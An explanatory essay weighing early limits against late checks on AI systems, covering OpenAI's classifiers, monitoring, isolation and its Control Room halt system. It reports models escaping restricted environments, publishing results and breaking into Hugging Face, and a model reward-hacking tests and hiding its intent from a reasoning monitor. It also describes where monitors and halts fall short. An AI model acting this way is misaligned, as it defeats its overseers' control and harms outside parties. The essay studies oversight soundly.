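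Unlike the classifier, cleared staff can ask where a dataset came from or visit the office that uses the answers. How much they can prevent depends on their access, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many exchanges they read or whether they can stop one. If they read a random 1% of exchanges and 20 exchanges break a red line, they have about an 18% chance of reading at least one of those 20. If 300 do, the chance is about 95%. Such spot checks could expose a standing surveillance programme but probably not a single misuse, and the staff would still have to recognise what they were reading.

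OpenAI's claim that its classifiers let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines is therefore too optimistic. The classifiers can reveal some violations but can't show that there are none. OpenAI has a stronger case for the layers taken together, especially if its staff can trace data and outputs beyond the conversation.

### Who may switch off the safeguard?

A supplier also needs the power to refuse, and the June memorandum may restrict that power. The memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

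OpenAI's agreement, which came three months earlier, gives the company full discretion over its safeguards. A classifier that blocks a request prevents one use, and a stricter update might count as a material modification. The two could be compatible if the government has approved the classifiers and their updates in advance. But the Pentagon would then have a say in what the classifiers block, and OpenAI could no longer tighten them on its own after discovering a misuse.

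The government has a serious reason for the policy, since soldiers could die if a supplier shut down a system during a battle. A narrower rule could forbid sudden shutdowns but let the supplier enforce limits both sides agreed on before deployment. Access controls and restricted connections to weapons would suit such a rule better than a classifier that changes from week to week, because commanders could know in advance what the system would not do.

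## When is a late check better than an early limit?

A late check is usually better than an early limit when a harm is easy to recognise in a finished proposal but hard to rule out beforehand. It can also catch faults that nobody predicted, whereas the designers of an early limit have to know what to exclude. Many systems use both, and the second measure adds less if it fails in the same cases as the first.

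### Checking a finished roster

Suppose software writes the weekly roster for 40 nurses, and nobody may work a day shift straight after a night shift. A short program can check a finished roster by reading each nurse's seven shifts. To guarantee that the software never produces an illegal roster, engineers would have to analyse or redesign the software, which may be a neural network that nobody fully understands. For this rule, the check gives the same assurance with much less work.

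A late check wouldn't help with a harm that the roster doesn't show, such as a night on which nobody in the ward knows how to run a ventilator. It also can't produce a legal roster itself, so if only one draft in a thousand is legal, it may be worth building the rule into the software that writes the drafts.

The hospital can have the check written by people who didn't help design the software. A supplier that tests its own product may be reluctant to find faults, or may test only for those it thought of during the design. But even a check written by outsiders isn't independent if both programs rely on the same outdated staff list.

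A late check is easier to revise than an early limit on what a model knows. If the rule changes, the hospital can edit the check the same day. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes data filtering and similar methods as altering a model's weights or its training, so correcting a mistake may require more training. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its biology filter, a late check, within weeks of a model's launch. But people can weaken a late check just as quickly, and a single setting left other Anthropic filters off for eleven months.

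Refusals also leave a record. If the check rejects 30 rosters in a week, all because of the same ward, managers can infer that the ward is short of staff. However, the record doesn't include the harms the check missed, and it is useful only if somebody reads it.

### Faults that nobody predicted

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The company's tests before deployment had not shown how the model would behave when it met a restriction. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then published a result that the user had wanted posted only on internal chat.

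OpenAI noticed the problem because it was monitoring a small group of users. It paused access and turned the incidents into new tests, which it could not have written beforehand. But it noticed too late to prevent the publication. Although it quickly withdrew the post, other people had already used the method in their own work.

The company's existing checks also had a gap. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, so they can miss a series of acceptable actions that leads to a result nobody would approve. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and staff judged all the misses to be minor. OpenAI gave no figures. It had also used real incidents to develop the safeguards, so the replay is weak evidence of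 how well they would catch new kinds of faults.

### What early limits cost

An early limit applies to options that nobody has examined yet, so it often removes good ones. Suppose a route planner excludes all unpaved roads because they are more dangerous on average. It also loses the safe ones, and a village with only unpaved roads gets no routes. A late check could judge each route separately and approve the safe ones.

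Mistakes like this are hard to notice. If a check refuses a route, the refusal is in the log and the driver may complain. But if the planner never proposes the route, the driver may assume that no better one exists. Similarly, a MONA agent that failed to learn AlphaGo's famous move would probably still have seemed a competent Go player.

Early limits can also be slow and expensive to introduce. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then isolated its research more strictly. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays". Staff had to decide job by job which work could resume, and in mid-August a significant number of jobs, some of them probably harmless, were still paused.

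Late checks can also take a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it monitored. Anthropic's chat filters add about 1%, but OpenAI's system also investigates long sequences of actions.

### What a chemical plant doesn't have

Chemical engineers have argued about this choice for decades. In the 1970s Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, urged designers to avoid hazards instead of adding equipment to control them. His slogan was "What you don't have, can't leak". In this approach, called inherently safer design, a plant keeps less of a dangerous substance, replaces it with a safer one, or runs the process under milder conditions.

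The hierarchy of hazard controls, a standard ranking in workplace safety, follows the same idea. The best option is to eliminate the hazard, and the next best is to substitute something safer. Engineering controls such as guards come third, followed by rules and training, and finally protective equipment.

In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic chemical, escaped from a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the liquid cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. The refrigeration unit and the flare were out of service, and the scrubber didn't stop the release.

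The plant made methyl isocyanate in one step and used it up in the next. Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, far less could have escaped, whatever the condition of the safety equipment.

A common objection is that removing one hazard can add another. Many early refrigerators used toxic gases such as ammonia. Manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer in a kitchen but turned out to damage the ozone layer. A factory that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries, which moves some of the risk to towns along the road. Similarly, removing toxic text from language models' training data sometimes made it easier to get toxic output from them. A redesigned system therefore still needs late checks, because it may have new hazards that its designers didn't expect.

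### Two checks that each miss 10%

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harms. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of what the first one missed, so together they miss 1%. If they fail on exactly the same harms, together they still miss 10%.

Most real pairs are somewhere in between. Imagine two pharmacists who check prescriptions against the same patient chart. In a share s of the dangerous cases, the chart omits an allergy, so both pharmacists pass the prescription. They miss each of the other dangerous cases independently with probability r. If each misses 10% overall, r = (0.1 − s)/(1 − s), and the share that both miss is

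s + (1 − s)r².

| Dangerous cases that the chart hides | Missed by two pharmacists | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

When 5% of the dangerous cases cannot be detected from the chart, a second pharmacist nearly halves the misses, but a third catches almost nothing more. A phone call to the patient would help more. Even if calls missed 20% of the dangerous cases, one pharmacist and one call would together miss only 2%, provided that their errors were independent. A weaker check can therefore add more than a stronger one if it draws on new evidence.

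Checks that use the same record tend to miss the same errors because none of them can distinguish cases that look identical in that record. Any number of reviewers who had only the database entry for the school in Minab would have made the same mistake.

An early limit and a late check often rely on different evidence, which makes them a promising pair. Multiplying their miss rates to get a combined rate would still be unwise without testing them together. The harms that get past the early limit may be unusually hard to recognise, so the late check may miss a larger share of them than of ordinary harms.

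### Reading the reasoning before the action

A late check can use evidence from earlier stages and still act at the end. For example, many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much more cheating a monitor catches when it can read a model's reasoning. During training on programming tasks, the model had learned two ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of this cheating, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. The monitor was a weaker model than the one it watched.

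In December 2025, OpenAI published a broader test, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitors again did substantially better when they could see the models' reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and most of the models tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

Later research has examined when the reasoning can help. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) focuses on the quantity

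I(Z; O | X),

where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the model's answer or action. It measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output to someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, reading the reasoning is no help in predicting the output. A positive value isn't enough by itself, because a real monitor may fail to understand what it reads.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets the standard that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part must appear in a form that a monitor can read. The paper therefore measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning includes every step the model needed. A harmful action that needs no reasoning could still leave nothing for the monitor to find.

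Evidence can disappear at the last stage. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (October 2026) tests models that run the text through the same layers several times before producing each token. Monitors did much worse when they saw only the final output than when they saw the reasoning. In several examples from one small model, more passes made the final answer shorter, and it no longer mentioned the hint in the prompt that had influenced it, although the reasoning still did.

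Developers can also destroy this evidence by accident. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for reasoning the monitor had flagged, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. Training against bad reasoning can make the late check much less useful, even though it seems like a sensible early limit.

### OpenAI's mix in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company combines its safeguards. A detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), divides them by stage:

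| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Everyday work by staff | Alignment training, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public | Alignment training, classifiers and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. This early limit leaves the model no connection for sending a harmful message, so nobody has to recognise one. The limit would be too restrictive for everyday work, where staff want the model to search the web and use the company's code and internal messages, so the company relies more on late checks there.

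Isolation failed again after the Hugging Face attack in July. On 20 September, a model in a restricted training environment found a gap and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system, a late check, raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

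OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks at two independent layers. It has also built Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if the job has been ordered to halt. Servers keep a temporary copy of each permission, so a halt order can take up to 35 seconds to work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request. Researchers don't need to build a stop function into their own programs.

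Thirty-five seconds is much faster than two and a half hours, but it is measured only from when the order arrives. Under rules published in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. An agent that acts every five seconds would take seven actions in 35 seconds, but 720 in an hour. OpenAI avoids much of this delay in the clearest cases by automatically stopping a job, as its system now does when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

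Even an automatic halt can't recall a message that the model has already sent. It can stop the later steps of a long attack, such as copying a large database, but only denying the model a connection can stop the first message. That message may do all the damage if it leaks a password.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Such a review can stop a badly protected run, but the reviewers can't examine every action the model will take.

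The isolation probably still has gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company had its own models attack the barriers, they found new paths to the internet, among other things. OpenAI can close the gaps it finds this way, but it still depends on monitoring to catch the others, which is how it learned of the gap in September.
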